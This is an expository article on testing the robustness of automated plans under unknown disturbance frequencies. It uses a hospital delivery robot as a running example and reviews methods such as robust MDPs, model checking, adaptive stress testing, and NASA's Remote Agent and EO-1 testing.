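A plan's robustness is the total probability of the cases in which it succeeds, so it can change when the probabilities of the cases change. Suppose the door between B and C is closed in 20% of runs during the day and 60% at night, but the designer observes it only during the day. The test gives A-B-C a robustness of 80%, but its robustness at night is 40%. If each case specifies everything that varies during a run, the error in the robustness can equal but not exceed the total variation distance between the assumed and true distributions. In this example, the error and the distance are both 0.4.

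More runs narrow the interval but don't reduce this error. Huang and colleagues ran 254,000 Monte Carlo trials of their planner in a simplified, randomly sampled version of the lunar base. In these trials, an action whose preconditions hold has all its intended effects with probability 0.847. At that rate, a sequence of three independent actions without retries succeeds in about 61% of runs. If the true rate were 0.80, the sequence would succeed in only 51%, but trials run at 0.847 would still give about 61%, however many there were.

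With historical data, the designer doesn't have to invent a distribution, but the data cover only the period when they were collected. The Yorkshire cases come from three weeks of winter mornings, so they provide little evidence about the same signals during roadworks in July. If the designer has no frequencies for the disturbances, robustness in this sense is undefined and the plan needs a different kind of test.

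A cause missing from the distribution has no effect on the result, however often it occurs in the building. Suppose the hospital robot's plan succeeds in all 298 test runs, so the lower end of the interval is 99%. If a bed blocks the corridor in 5% of real runs but in none of the tests, the plan's true robustness could be as low as 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, even if the interval is correct for all the other runs.

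## How can a plan be tested when the frequencies are unknown?

In a newly opened hospital, the designer may know that staff can close the door between B and C but have no record of how often they do. A sampling test requires that frequency. Other tests require less information, such as a list of doubts about the model, a list of possible events, or a range for each probability.

### Marking the doubtful parts of a model

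Designers often know which parts of a model they are unsure about. In *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do let the designer mark those parts, an idea they credit to Garland and Lesh (2002). Each mark adds a possible precondition or effect to an action, with a weight between 0 and 1 for how likely the designer thinks that precondition or effect is to be real. The default weight is 1/2.

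Each mark either holds or doesn't, so m marks define 2ᵐ candidate models. The method assumes one of them is the true model. A candidate's probability is the product of w for every mark that holds in it and 1 − w for every mark that doesn't, where w is the mark's weight. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the candidates in which it reaches the goal.

Suppose the door between B and C is open at the start, and the designer has three doubts:

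1. Driving from A to B may trip a sensor that closes the door.
2. Driving from B to C may require the door to be open. If it is a swing door, the robot can push through.
3. Arriving at C may set off a chime.

A-B-C fails only if the first two marks both hold. They do in two of the eight candidates, one with the chime and one without, so the plan works in six and scores 6/8 = 0.75. If the designer is fairly sure that the door has to be open and gives the second mark a weight of 0.9, the score falls to 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. A-D-E-C works in all eight candidates, so it scores 1 whatever the weights. Any score between 0 and 1 therefore depends on the designer's guesses about probabilities, but a perfect score does not.

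The score of 0.75 is how confident the designer should be that A-B-C works in this hospital, not the share of runs in which it will work. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, an unknown fact about the domain has the same consequence every time, so A-B-C will either work in this hospital or keep failing.

Multiplying the weights also assumes that the doubts are independent. If the sensor and the door came as one automatic unit, the first two marks might either both hold or both fail. A-B-C would then score 0.5 instead of 0.75.

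### Counting candidates

Thirty marks give more than a billion candidates, and no known method can always avoid the equivalent of counting them. Nguyen and colleagues show that computing a plan's exact score is #P-complete, even if all candidates are equally likely. #P is a class of problems that involve counting solutions, and #P-complete problems are among the hardest in it. They are at least as hard as any problem in NP, which only requires deciding whether a solution exists.

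Counting the candidates in which a plan works is difficult when harmful pairs share marks. In the three-mark example, suppose the plan also fails if the second and third marks both hold. Each harmful pair alone leaves the plan working in 3/4 of the candidates. Multiplying these fractions gives 9/16, or 4.5 of 8 candidates, but the correct count is 5 because the two pairs share a mark. With hundreds of overlapping pairs, there is no known shortcut to the exact count. Finding one candidate in which the plan works is still easy, because the plan works when no mark holds.

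If an estimate is enough, the designer can draw candidates at random according to their weights and run the plan in each, as in a Monte Carlo test. The number of draws needed for a given precision does not grow with the number of marks.

### Why more robust plans tend to be longer

Nguyen and colleagues also searched for plans that reach a required score. They turned each mark into a hidden fact that stays fixed during a run, then used a planner that can handle unknown initial states. In one test, robots had to load heavy containers onto trucks in two cities. Each manufacturer's robots had a 70% chance of being unable to lift them, independently of the other manufacturers' robots. With five manufacturers, the plan had 48 actions for a required score of 0.3 and 66 for 0.4. In a test with satellites that had three types of instrument, the plan grew from 10 actions at 0.3 to 37 at 0.4 and 53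 at 0.6.

The extra actions are mostly backups, such as bringing a second robot in case the first cannot lift the container. Backups help because, in this method, an action whose preconditions do not hold has no effect and the plan continues. Under the usual definition of an executable plan, the first robot's failure would end the plan.

However, some of the extra length comes from the planner. Robots from k manufacturers can load a container with probability 1 − 0.7ᵏ, so two manufacturers give 0.51. When only two were available, the planner reached the required 0.4 with 42 actions, 24 fewer than with five. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the unnecessary actions to a simplification in the planner. The results are good evidence that robustness can require longer plans, but the increase needed is smaller than the one measured.

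### Events at the worst moment

In *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events*, Chrpa and Karpas have the designer list the exogenous events, each with preconditions and effects like an action, without assigning them weights. Any finite sequence of these events may occur before, between or after the agent's actions, as long as each event's preconditions hold when it occurs. They call a plan robust if it succeeds no matter which of these events occur and when.

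To make this exact, let δ(S) be the set of all states that events can produce from the states in S, including those in S itself. For a plan a₁, …, aₙ that starts in s₀, the possible states are

S₀ = δ({s₀})

Sᵢ = δ({γ(s, aᵢ) : s is in Sᵢ₋₁})

The plan is robust if the preconditions of each action aᵢ hold in every state in Sᵢ₋₁, and the goal holds in every state in Sₙ.

Suppose staff can open or close the hospital door at any time. After the robot moves from A to B, S₁ contains two states, one with the door open and one with it closed. The move from B to C requires an open door, so A-B-C is not robust, but A-D-E-C is.

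Chrpa and Karpas give two ways to check a plan. The exact method turns the check into a classical planning problem. A planner must keep the plan's actions in their original order but may insert events wherever they are possible. Its goal is to make a precondition false just before the action that needs it, or to make the original goal false at the end. For A-B-C, it can let the robot drive to B and then close the door. If the planner proves that its problem has no solution, the original plan is robust. Like classical planning, this check is PSPACE-complete.

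The faster check records which values each variable might have. Events can add values to this record but never remove them, while an action sets each variable it changes to a single value. If the next action needs a variable to have a particular value and the variable might have a different one, the check rejects the plan. The check runs in polynomial time. Every plan that passes is robust, but some robust plans fail. For example, a ship might have only enough fuel for two moves. Because the check never removes the value "full tank", it treats the ship as able to go anywhere along its route and may reject a plan that stays out of the ship's reach.

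### How ordinary plans did

Chrpa and Karpas tested 18 problems, each of which had at least one robust plan. In some, underwater vehicles collected samples while ships crossed their area. In others, robots carried fragile items, which could break if a robot had both hands full. A standard planner called LAMA produced a plan for each problem with the events left out. Only 8 of the 18 plans were robust. In the six problems where a vehicle could dive under the ships, only one plan was robust, because diving served no purpose when the ships' movements were left out.

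Planning and checking together took less than 0.3 seconds per problem, and the two checks always agreed. This is weak evidence that the faster check is usually right. Whenever a plan was robust, LAMA could prove it by showing that the harmful outcome was unreachable, so the problems did not include the kind of case where the two checks can disagree.

Chrpa and Karpas then searched for robust plans directly. For the 10 problems where LAMA's plan had failed, the robust plans were only two to four actions longer. But the search used no heuristic and took up to 863 seconds.

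The main weakness of this test is that it is too cautious. It rejects a plan that a one-in-a-million event could ruin, just as it rejects one that fails every other day. The model also has no durations, so a ship may cross the whole area while a vehicle moves one square. Giving the hospital robot an action that opens the door wouldn't make A-B-C robust, since somebody could close the door again before the robot drives through. In a related paper, Chrpa and Karpas let the agent wait for a suitable moment before its next action, which makes some of these cases solvable.

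### Probabilities that lie in a range

A few observations may not give a reliable frequency, but they can give a range. Buffet and Aberdeen (2004), in *Planning with Robust (L)RTDP*, plan with such ranges. They start from a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, the probabilities can take any value in a given set, and the planner assumes that an opponent chooses the worst ones. The lowest expected cost that the planner can guarantee from state s satisfies

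J(s) = minₐ max_T Σ T(s′) [c(s, a, s′) + J(s′)]

Here T ranges over the allowed probabilities of the next state s′, and c is the cost of the step. The planner chooses the action a that minimises the cost, given that the opponent will maximise it.

The opponent's best choice is easy to compute. Suppose a move takes the robot to C with probability 0.6 to 0.9, leaves it at B with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and sends it into the wrong room with probability 0 to 0.2. The opponent first gives each outcome its lowest probability, and these add up to 0.7. It then adds as much as possible of the remaining 0.3 to the worst outcome, and the rest to the next worst. The wrong room ends up with 0.2, B with 0.2 and C with 0.6.

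The range of plausible values for a single probability can change the robust choice of route. If the hospital robot turns back at a closed door, the route through B takes 4 + 6p minutes on average, where p is the probability that the door is closed. Suppose the designer has watched 25 runs and found the door closed in 5. The best estimate of p is 20%, which gives the route through B an average of 5.2 minutes, compared with 6 minutes through D and E. But the 95% interval for p runs from about 4% to 36%. At 36%, the route through B takes about 6.2 minutes, so the robust choice is D and E. After 100 runs with the same share of closed doors, the upper end of the interval falls to 28% and the worst average for B to 5.7 minutes, so the robust choice is B.

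### What the opponent costs

A robust choice can add a lot to a plan's cost if the opponent's values are wrong. Buffet and Aberdeen compare two actions that an agent can repeat until one succeeds. The first has a cost of 1 per attempt and succeeds with probability 0.3, so its average total cost is 3.33. The second has a slightly lower cost per attempt, but its probability of success could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Its average total cost is 2.90 at the most likely value of 0.3, but 8.90 at 0.1. The robust planner picks the first action, which is better only if the second one's true probability is below about 0.26.

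Another example, the construction of a skyscraper, was designed to show the benefits of robust planning. Several steps offered a choice between a task with a high but uncertain chance of success and one with a lower but exactly known chance. The robust plan reduced the probability of failure in the worst case from about 73% to 56%, but raised it from about 28% to 50% if the estimated probabilities were correct.

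This caution arises partly because the opponent can pick the worst value separately for every state and action. Buffet and Aberdeen compare this to a goalkeeper who sees which way the ball is going before diving. In another test, a car had to build up speed to climb a hill, and the ranges came from 1,000 simulated samples of each action in each state. The predicted time to the goal was still more than 2.5 times as long in the worst case.

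If the ranges contain the true probabilities, the true average cost cannot exceed the computed worst case, but the ranges can be wrong. The method that Buffet and Aberdeen use to compute them gives a range of zero width when every observation is the same. After ten runs in which the door was open, it would treat an open door as certain, while the uniform prior used for sampling tests would put the lower end of the interval at 76%.

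The model must also have the Markov property, which it loses if it omits the door. Suppose each attempt to drive from B to C fails with a probability between 12% and 28%. Even if the opponent always chooses 28%, the probability of four failures in a row is only 0.6%, compared with 20% in the original hospital.

### Checking every run of a model

Model checking does not require probabilities. A model checker either proves that a property holds in every run of a model or returns a counterexample, a run that violates the property. But when applied to a planning model, a checker can return runs that no sound planner would produce as a plan.

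*Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) demonstrates this with a model of cave diving. A diver uses one oxygen tank for each swim and each photo and can surface only at the entrance. The goal is to photograph the first cave and return to the surface. The safety property is that the diver is never stranded underwater without a full tank.

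When given no goal, the checker found a run in which the diver prepares one tank, enters the water, swims to the cave and gets stranded. This run is not a plan because it doesn't achieve the goal, and a designer who took it seriously might add restrictions that block useful plans. When Shrinah and Eder required the run to achieve the full goal, the checker returned one in which the diver takes the photo, surfaces, then re-enters the water and gets stranded. A planner would have stopped when the diver surfaced.

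They therefore require a counterexample to achieve the goal as well as violate the property, and they allow no action once the goal holds. With these two changes, an exhaustive search found no counterexample. This proves that every plan for that goal is safe in the model, as long as the planner never includes unnecessary steps. The proof covers one initial state and one goal, so the designer has to repeat the check for others.

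The added goal can reduce or increase the computation needed for the check. In tests on an artificial model without errors, the checker Spin explored fewer states because it could stop at the goal. When there was an error before the goal, Spin explored more states because it had to continue from the error until it found a path to the goal.

The constraint is useful for finding mistakes in a planning model, but it can hide the effects of disturbances. If the designer adds a leaking tank to the model, Shrinah and Eder's check would discard any run in which the leak strands the diver, because that run never reaches the goal. To test a finished plan against disturbances, the designer should instead fix the plan's actions and have the checker vary only the disturbances, as Chrpa and Karpas do in their exact check.

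### Searching for the most likely failure

Exhaustive checks become impractical for large models and simulators. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for failures instead of trying to rule them out. It looks for the most likely failure, because some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment.

A learning program chooses the disturbances in a simulator and receives a reward for each run. The reward has three parts:

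- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
- a penalty if it does not, equal to how far the run was from failing
- log p for every disturbance along the way, where p is its probability

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the highest reward goes to the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. The program only has to control the seed of the random number generator and can work without access to the simulator's internals. Controlling the seed also lets it replay any failure exactly.

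Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They counted a near miss when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found near misses in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. The encounters started from positions that were likely to lead to a near miss, so these figures are not failure rates. The search also did clearly better than random sampling with the same computing time.

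In some of the three-aircraft cases, all three pilots received the same instruction and the aircraft stayed at similar heights. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. Many of the other failures required very unusual flying, such as a pilot first doing the opposite of what the system advised.

The search found no near miss in 82 of the two-aircraft encounters, either because none was possible or because the search failed to find one. A failed search does not prove that an encounter is safe, although a longer one provides more evidence that it is.

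The method can also compare two systems by searching for disturbances that make one fail but not the other. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters in each direction. They found near misses that occurred only with ACAS X in 10 encounters, and near misses that occurred only with the older system, TCAS, in 22. A designer could use the same approach to find situations that a new plan handles worse than the old one.

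Later work has applied the method to other vehicles. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the tree search Lee and colleagues used. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method for ships, where the disturbances can include weather and sensor noise.

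Adaptive stress testing only partly solves the problem of unknown frequencies, because it needs a probability for every disturbance. The designer's rough guesses can fill the gap. They affect which failure the search reports as most likely, but any failure it finds does occur in the simulator. Lee and colleagues also assume that disturbances are independent over time, given the simulator's state. If the simulator does not track the state of the hospital's door, repeated failures at the door will look too unlikely, and the search may report a rarer failure first.

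### Guarantee, cost and caution

| Method | What a good result guarantees | Cost | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked models | A score of 1 means the plan works in every candidate | Exact score is #P-complete, but sampling can estimate it | Low, since unlikely candidates count for less |
| Events at the worst moment | The plan succeeds whatever the listed events do | PSPACE-complete, with a faster check that rejects some robust plans | High, since rare events count as much as common ones |
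| Probability ranges | The average cost stays below a computed limit | 1.2 to 2.9 times as many updates as ordinary planning in two tests | High, since every probability takes its worst value |
| Goal-constrained checking | Every plan for one goal is safe in the model | Can require exploring every reachable state | Low, and it can miss failures that prevent the goal |
| Adaptive stress testing | None, but any failure found is real in the simulator | Many simulated runs | Low, since likely failures come first |

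All these guarantees cover only the possibilities the designer listed. Within that limit, the event check is a good first test for the hospital robot because it is fast and needs no numbers. A-D-E-C passes, so if 6-minute trips are acceptable, the designer needs no further data about the door. If shorter trips matter, the counterexample to A-B-C shows that the designer needs to measure how often the door is closed. The range calculation then shows when the designer has enough data.

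## How are disturbances found that nobody listed?

Suppose the hospital robot's designer writes both the planning model and the test model from the same floor plan, which does not show doors. Neither model contains a door, so A-B-C succeeds in every simulated run, however many there are.

Having a different person write the test model helps if they overlook different things from the planning model's author. If each misses a fifth of the relevant facts, independently of the other, only 4% of the facts are missing from both models. But two people who work from the same floor plan will probably miss the same facts, and in the worst case both models lack the full 20%. Designers therefore need information that did not come from the planning model. They usually start by asking other people, which takes little effort, and finish by gathering information from the building itself.

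### Asking how each assumption could fail

In a hazard analysis of a planning model, the designer writes down each assumption and asks how it could be false, what harm would follow and what the robot would observe. The assumptions of classical planning provide a starting list. For the hospital robot, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Assumption | How it could be false | What the executor would observe |
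|---|---|---|
| The robot starts at A | Staff moved it overnight | The wrong location before the first move |
| A move always reaches the next place | A door, a bed or a wet floor stops the robot | The robot is still at B |
| Every move takes 2 minutes | The battery is weak | A late arrival |
| Only the robot changes anything | A nurse closes a door behind the robot | The robot cannot go back |
| The sample stays in the tray | Somebody takes it out | Nothing |

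The last row is especially useful. No log will ever show a missing sample unless the designer adds a sensor to the tray.

Some of the answers should come from people who did not write the model, such as nurses and porters. The 2005 ICAPS workshop volume describes a review of this kind for EO-1, a NASA satellite whose onboard software plans its observations of the Earth. Experts on each part of the spacecraft studied the commands the software could send and listed the ways it could do damage.

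One hazard was that an instrument might overheat if it stayed on too long, and one of the cameras had a limit of 19 minutes. The team added a safeguard at each of four levels. Ground staff checked that every command to turn the instrument on was followed by one to turn it off. The planner always scheduled the two commands together. The executor timed the instrument and turned it off if necessary, and the satellite's basic flight software could also shut it down. The timers work regardless of what caused the delay, so they cover causes that nobody on the review thought of.

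A hazard analysis still depends on the imagination of the people doing it. The door is in the table only because "a move always reaches the next place" is broad enough to make somebody think of doors.

### Writing the tests independently

The EO-1 team also wrote a safety monitor, a program that checked the commands sent to the satellite for violations of the safety rules. Its developers knew nothing about the planner's or the executor's model. On the most realistic testbeds, the team used a simulator developed separately from the planning software, which included systems and resources missing from both models.

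However, independently written code can still have the same gaps in knowledge. The safety monitor enforced the rules that came out of the safety review, so if the experts had missed a hazard, the monitor would have missed it too. The simulator on the team's desktop computers, where most of the tests ran, compared the satellite's activities with the constraints in the planner's own model, so it could detect when the planner violated a constraint but not when the model lacked one.

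The team generated some of the executor's checks automatically from the planner's model. This keeps the checks consistent with the model, but it also copies any mistakes in the model into the checks. In the published example, an instrument's cover must be open for calibration according to the text, but both the model and the generated check require it to be "closed". This may be only a misprint or a confusing name. Comparing the check with the model cannot show whether the model is wrong, because the two agree.

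### How NASA tested the Remote Agent planner

In May 1999, Remote Agent became the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft, the Deep Space 1 probe. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how the team tested its planner. They saw "little point in validating the model against itself", so they wrote a separate list of requirements in English and asked spacecraft engineers to review it. They then translated the requirements into logic, and a program checked every plan against them. They acknowledge that the list may have been incomplete and the translation may have contained errors.

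The team varied 20 inputs, including the plan's start time, the health of the camera, the spacecraft's orientation, the number of targets to photograph and the time needed for turns. Even a few values for each input gave about 31 billion combinations, so the team chose a set of tests in which each value of an input appeared at least once with each value of every other input. One test covers up to 190 such pairs, so 126 tests were enough. In another 119 tests, the team changed one input at a time from a standard case, which made the cause of a failure easier to find. There were also 22 tests of the planner's interfaces. These add up to 267 tests, although the paper gives the total as 289.

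The tests of pairs and single values found 129 bugs. Interface tests and ordinary development work found another 64. Testing every pair of values can still miss a bug that requires a particular combination of three. The team found one such bug by chance. It depended on the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next photographs and the length of a turn.

The tests ran in about half a day, but each round took nearly six weeks of work. About half of that work was updating the tests after changes to the model and interfaces, and much of the rest was working out why tests had failed.

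Shortly before the flight, the mission's managers cut the scenario from six days to two. Most of the tests had been variations on the original scenario, so they provided less evidence about the new one. The team identified 25 start times at which the structure of the plan would change, ran 88 tests around them and found two more bugs.

The planner made no errors in flight, but Smith and colleagues could not say how reliable it was. They had no way to measure how much of the model their tests had exercised, and they had chosen many of the test values by intuition. The tests also checked only whether the planner produced correct plans. A different kind of test was needed to check whether the software could cope when the spacecraft did something unexpected.

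### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how the system responds. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues explain in *Remote Agent Experiment* that the team could not count on a real failure during such a short flight, so they fed the software false sensor readings. In one scenario, the readings showed that a camera's power switch was stuck on. The software was meant to try several times to turn the camera off, then make a new plan that left it on. In another, the readings showed the orientation error that a stuck thruster valve would cause. The software could not tell which of two valves was stuck, but it could switch to a control mode that worked in either case.

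These readings reproduce only the symptoms that the team expected from each fault. A tester can also inject a symptom without choosing a cause. The hospital robot might end up in the wrong place for countless reasons, but its model has only five places. After each of the two moves in A-B-C, the tester can put the simulated robot in each of the four wrong places, which takes eight tests. Another eight tests can repeat each of these errors every time the robot tries the move. One of these would expose a robot that retries forever at B, even if the tester had never thought of a door.

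The EO-1 team's simulator allowed similar tests. Testers could change any of its variables at any moment, including to represent events outside the planner's model. Testing every combination of one normal and one faulty value per variable would have taken more than 68 billion runs, so the team tested random variations on a standard mission. But such tests can only change what the simulator represents, so they will never remove the sample from the tray if the simulator has no variable for it.

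### Trials on real hardware

Real hardware has the features that nobody thought to simulate, but tests on it are slow. On one testbed with spare flight hardware, the Remote Agent team could run only ten tests in four weeks. The team's simplest testbed ran 35 times faster than real time, but it simulated little more than the messages between programs and their delays.

They therefore tried unusual situations mostly on the cheaper testbeds and used the realistic ones mainly for the expected scenario. Bernard and colleagues argue that the results would carry over, because the commands and the range of possible responses were the same on every testbed. This is reasonable for faults the team already knew about, but it is a weakness for unknown faults, because the team ran the fewest and most ordinary tests on the testbeds most likely to reveal them.

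Field trials can limit the risk by giving the planner control in stages. In July 2003, EO-1 carried out commands that its planning software had generated on the ground. The software first took a scientific observation on its own in January 2004. The hospital robot could make its first trips with an empty tray, then carry samples with a porter walking behind it.

### A failure that a better model would not have prevented

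The morning after Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, it failed to carry out a command. The spacecraft was healthy, and nothing was wrong with the planner's description of it. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, trace the failure to a programming error in the executor. Two of its tasks exchanged signals, and the error could stop both of them:

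1. One task checks whether a new signal has arrived.
2. It finds none, so it decides to wait for one.
3. The signal arrives just before the task starts waiting.
4. The task misses the signal and waits for another. The other task will not send one until it hears from the first, so both wait forever.

This is a deadlock. It occurs only if the signal arrives in the brief gap between the check and the wait, which had not happened in more than 300 hours of system tests. A model checker can find such an error because it tries every possible order of events. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues used one to find the same mistake in another part of the executor, but their analysis ended before programmers wrote the part that failed in flight.

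The mission team designed a shorter scenario, which completed the remaining objectives three days later. They also wrote a fix but decided not to send it to the spacecraft, because they had not tested it enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again.

Software faults and model errors can look alike in a log. If the hospital robot's log contains the entry "predicted C, observed B", the door may have been closed, or the executor may never have sent the command to move. Adding a door to the model helps only if a closed door was the cause. The log should therefore include the commands the executor sent and the replies it received. If the software did what its specification requires and the result was still unexpected, the designer should look for an error in the model.

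The organisers of the 2005 ICAPS workshop wrote that most errors in planning systems are in the domain models. But 109 of the Remote Agent planner's 193 recorded bugs were in the planning engine or its interfaces, probably because its software was new. EO-1 used an already thoroughly tested planner and executor, so most of the new work and most of the opportunity for error were in the models.

### From a surprise to an explanation

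A useful log records every difference between the predicted and observed states, including harmless ones. A move that takes 3 minutes instead of 2 may be the first sign of building work. Designers can make such comparisons before deployment if they have records from earlier operations. The EO-1 team gave the planner past requests and compared its commands with those the ground staff had sent. If two commands were in a different order, the model might lack a constraint. The team also compared the planner's predictions with measurements from the satellite.

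The next step is to find the cause. In 2005, the operators of the Mars rover Opportunity noticed that it was moving less than expected. They could not see the ground clearly enough to know why, but they inferred that the rover was stuck in loose soil and planned its escape on that basis. Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk (2012), in *DISCOVERHISTORY*, present an algorithm that makes such inferences. Its model includes facts that the agent cannot observe, and events that occur automatically as soon as their preconditions hold. When an observation contradicts the predicted history, the algorithm can repair the history in three ways:

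- add an event that the agent did not see
- remove a predicted event and assume that one of its preconditions was false
- assume that a hidden fact was true from the start

Suppose a rover tries to drive east but stays where it is. The algorithm removes the predicted event in which the rover moves. That event requires there to be no pit at the rover's location, so the algorithm adds the assumption that a pit was there from the start. The history is now consistent, and the planner can plan for the rover to dig itself out. If several explanations are possible, the algorithm chooses those that change the history least.

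Molineaux and colleagues tested this on 25 random problems in each of two simulated domains. Their agent, which tried to explain surprises, achieved 78.7% of its goals with rovers and 76.0% with satellites. A version that only replanned after a surprise achieved 65.3% and 52.5%. This is good evidence that working out the cause of a surprise helps when hidden facts affect later actions.

However, the models already contained the pits, winds and fuel leaks that caused the surprises. The algorithm can infer that an unseen event happened only if the model includes that kind of event. If the hospital robot's model has no door and nothing else that could explain why the robot is still at B, the algorithm finds no explanation and starts a new history from the latest observation. The designer should look at these cases first, because nothing in the model accounts for them. An omission is harder to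 notice if the model contains a wrong explanation that fits, such as a faulty motor.

### An agent that edits its own simulator

In *EMPIRIC*, a language-model agent controls a robot and writes code for the robot's simulator. The agent can add new kinds of causes to the simulator, which at first covers motion and contact but leaves out effects such as glue, wind or heating.

The agent attaches an expected outcome to each step of a plan, for example that two glued blocks will rise together. If the outcome doesn't happen, the plan normally stops. The agent can then replay its recorded actions in the simulator and look for where the predictions go wrong. It first tries to explain the difference by adjusting quantities such as friction. If no values fit, it writes code for a new mechanism.

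The new code may need a hidden variable. With glue, for example, two blocks may separate in one attempt and stay together in the next, although they look the same both times. The agent can explain this by adding a variable for how long the blocks have been touching and a rule that they bond after a certain time. This restores the Markov property, as adding the door to the hospital robot's model did.

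To choose an experiment, the agent draws several plausible sets of values for the unknown quantities and simulates the experiment with each. Let rᵢ be the probability of a particular yes-or-no result under draw i. The expected information from the experiment is

I = H(average of rᵢ) − average of H(rᵢ)

Here H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r) measures how uncertain a result with probability r is. If half of the draws predict that the blocks will certainly hold and the other half predict that they will certainly separate, I is 1 bit, the maximum. If every draw gives a 50% chance because the sensor is unreliable, I is 0, because the result is just as hard to predict but would not help the agent choose between the draws.

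The researchers tested the agent in five simulated domains, with five runs in each, and it completed all 25. Of three other agents that used the same language model, the one with no simulator completed 16 runs, the one with the incomplete physics engine completed 14, and the one that wrote its own simulator from scratch completed 16. An agent with the correct physics also completed all 25, so the learned models were good enough for these tasks.

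Estimating uncertainty mattered most when a mistake was permanent. In one domain, the robot released balloons to raise a box to a certain height, and balloons burst if they hit the ceiling. The full agent completed all five runs, but a version that ignored its uncertainty completed three. In a single recorded run on a real robot, the agent needed only two gusts from a fan to estimate the wind's force and the weights of two dominoes. It then predicted that a domino would slide 10.1 cm, and the domino slid 9.9 cm.

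The simulated results are strong for these tasks, though 25 successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 89%. They are weaker evidence that the agent can discover something completely unexpected. The researchers gave the agent the layout of each scene and chose which features of the objects it could measure. The language model had almost certainly read about glue, wind and heating during its training, and the goal of the glue task was to glue blocks into a bridge. The experiments therefore show that an agent can supply a familiar mechanism that its simulator lacks. The method is also slower, with a median of 107 minutes per run compared with 64 for the agent without a simulator.

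### Robots with incomplete or outdated memories

An agent can learn from a surprise only if it notices one. Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, test this by putting errors into a robot's memory. In seven simulated household tasks, such as fetching a jug of water, the robot begins with accurate, incomplete or outdated information. In some versions, the object it needs is also hidden in a cupboard, replaced by something similar or missing altogether. The researchers ran 450 episodes with each of three planners, all of which used the same language model:

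- ReAct chooses one action at a time after looking at the latest observations. It succeeded in 45% of episodes.
- VLM-TAMP sets intermediate goals with the language model and uses a PDDL planner to reach them. It succeeded in 32%.
- Tru-POMDP keeps several weighted hypotheses about the goal and the locations of objects. It succeeded in 33%.

Muriki and colleagues also give a score that combines progress with efficiency. They multiply the share of the task's requirements that the robot met by the ratio of the number of actions a person needed to the number the robot used, which cannot exceed 1. A robot that meets three of four requirements in 20 actions, when a person needed 15, scores 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56.

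| Memory at the start | ReAct | VLM-TAMP | Tru-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Incomplete | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Outdated | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

ReAct did best with accurate memory, but the other two did best with outdated memory. Muriki and colleagues suggest that a conflict between memory and observation may have prompted useful exploration, but they did not test this explanation.

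Individual episodes show how a planner can fail to notice a problem. VLM-TAMP sometimes stopped after carrying out all its planned actions with the task unfinished, because it did not recheck the overall goal. ReAct sometimes kept returning to places it had already searched for an object that was not in the house. It is hard to detect that an object is missing because no single observation shows that it is absent everywhere.

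The benchmark contains only problems that the researchers listed in advance, so it measures how planners respond to known kinds of error. But a designer can use the same idea to test how well a search finds omissions.

### Estimating how much is still missing

Smith and colleagues suggest comparing test strategies by planting faults and counting how many each strategy finds. For example, the hospital robot's designer could secretly delete 20 facts from the planning model and ask the testers to look for omissions. If they find 15 of the 20, along with 30 genuine omissions, their success rate is 75%. That suggests there were about 40 genuine omissions, of which 10 remain. The estimate is probably too optimistic, because the designer can delete only facts that somebody already knows, and the genuine omissions are likely to be harder to find.

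A log of real disturbances provides an estimate that does not require planted faults. Alan Turing devised the method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Let N be the number of disturbances in the log and n₁ the number of types that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next disturbance will be of a new type is

n₁ / N

If 10 of 500 logged disturbances are of types seen only once, the chance is about 10/500, or 2%.

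This works because the last entry in a log is of a new type only if that type appears nowhere else in the log. Of the 500 entries here, 10 have a type that appears only once, so if the order of the entries is random, the last one had a 2% chance of being new. The next entry has almost the same chance.

The estimate has a standard error of about √(n₁ + 2n₂)/N, where n₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If there are five such types, the standard error is √20/500, or 0.9 percentage points, so the true chance could plausibly be from close to zero to almost 4%. If it is 2%, a robot that meets 2,500 disturbances a year would meet about 50 whose types are not in the log. The estimate gives a slow lift and an open stairwell the same weight, so the designer still has to consider how much harm a new type could do.

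The method assumes that disturbances are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Suppose ten rare incidents, such as a fire drill, each block the robot three times in one afternoon. None of them appears exactly once, so they add nothing to n₁, and the estimate may be far too low. Counting each incident once reduces this problem. The estimate also doesn't apply to tests like those of the Remote Agent planner, because the team chose the inputs systematically instead of drawing them at random from flight conditions.

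The result also depends on how the designer defines a type. Splitting "blocked corridor" into beds, trolleys and cleaning carts can raise n₁ without any change in the hospital. The log contains only disturbances the executor can detect, so a sample that disappears from the tray unnoticed is never counted.

Moving the robot to another hospital changes which disturbances occur and how often. Suppose the lifts in the new hospital require a key card, unlike those in the old one, and cause 5% of the new hospital's disturbances. The chance that the first disturbance there is of a new type is then at least 5%, even if the estimate from the old log is 2%. More data from the old hospital would not reveal the problem with the lifts.

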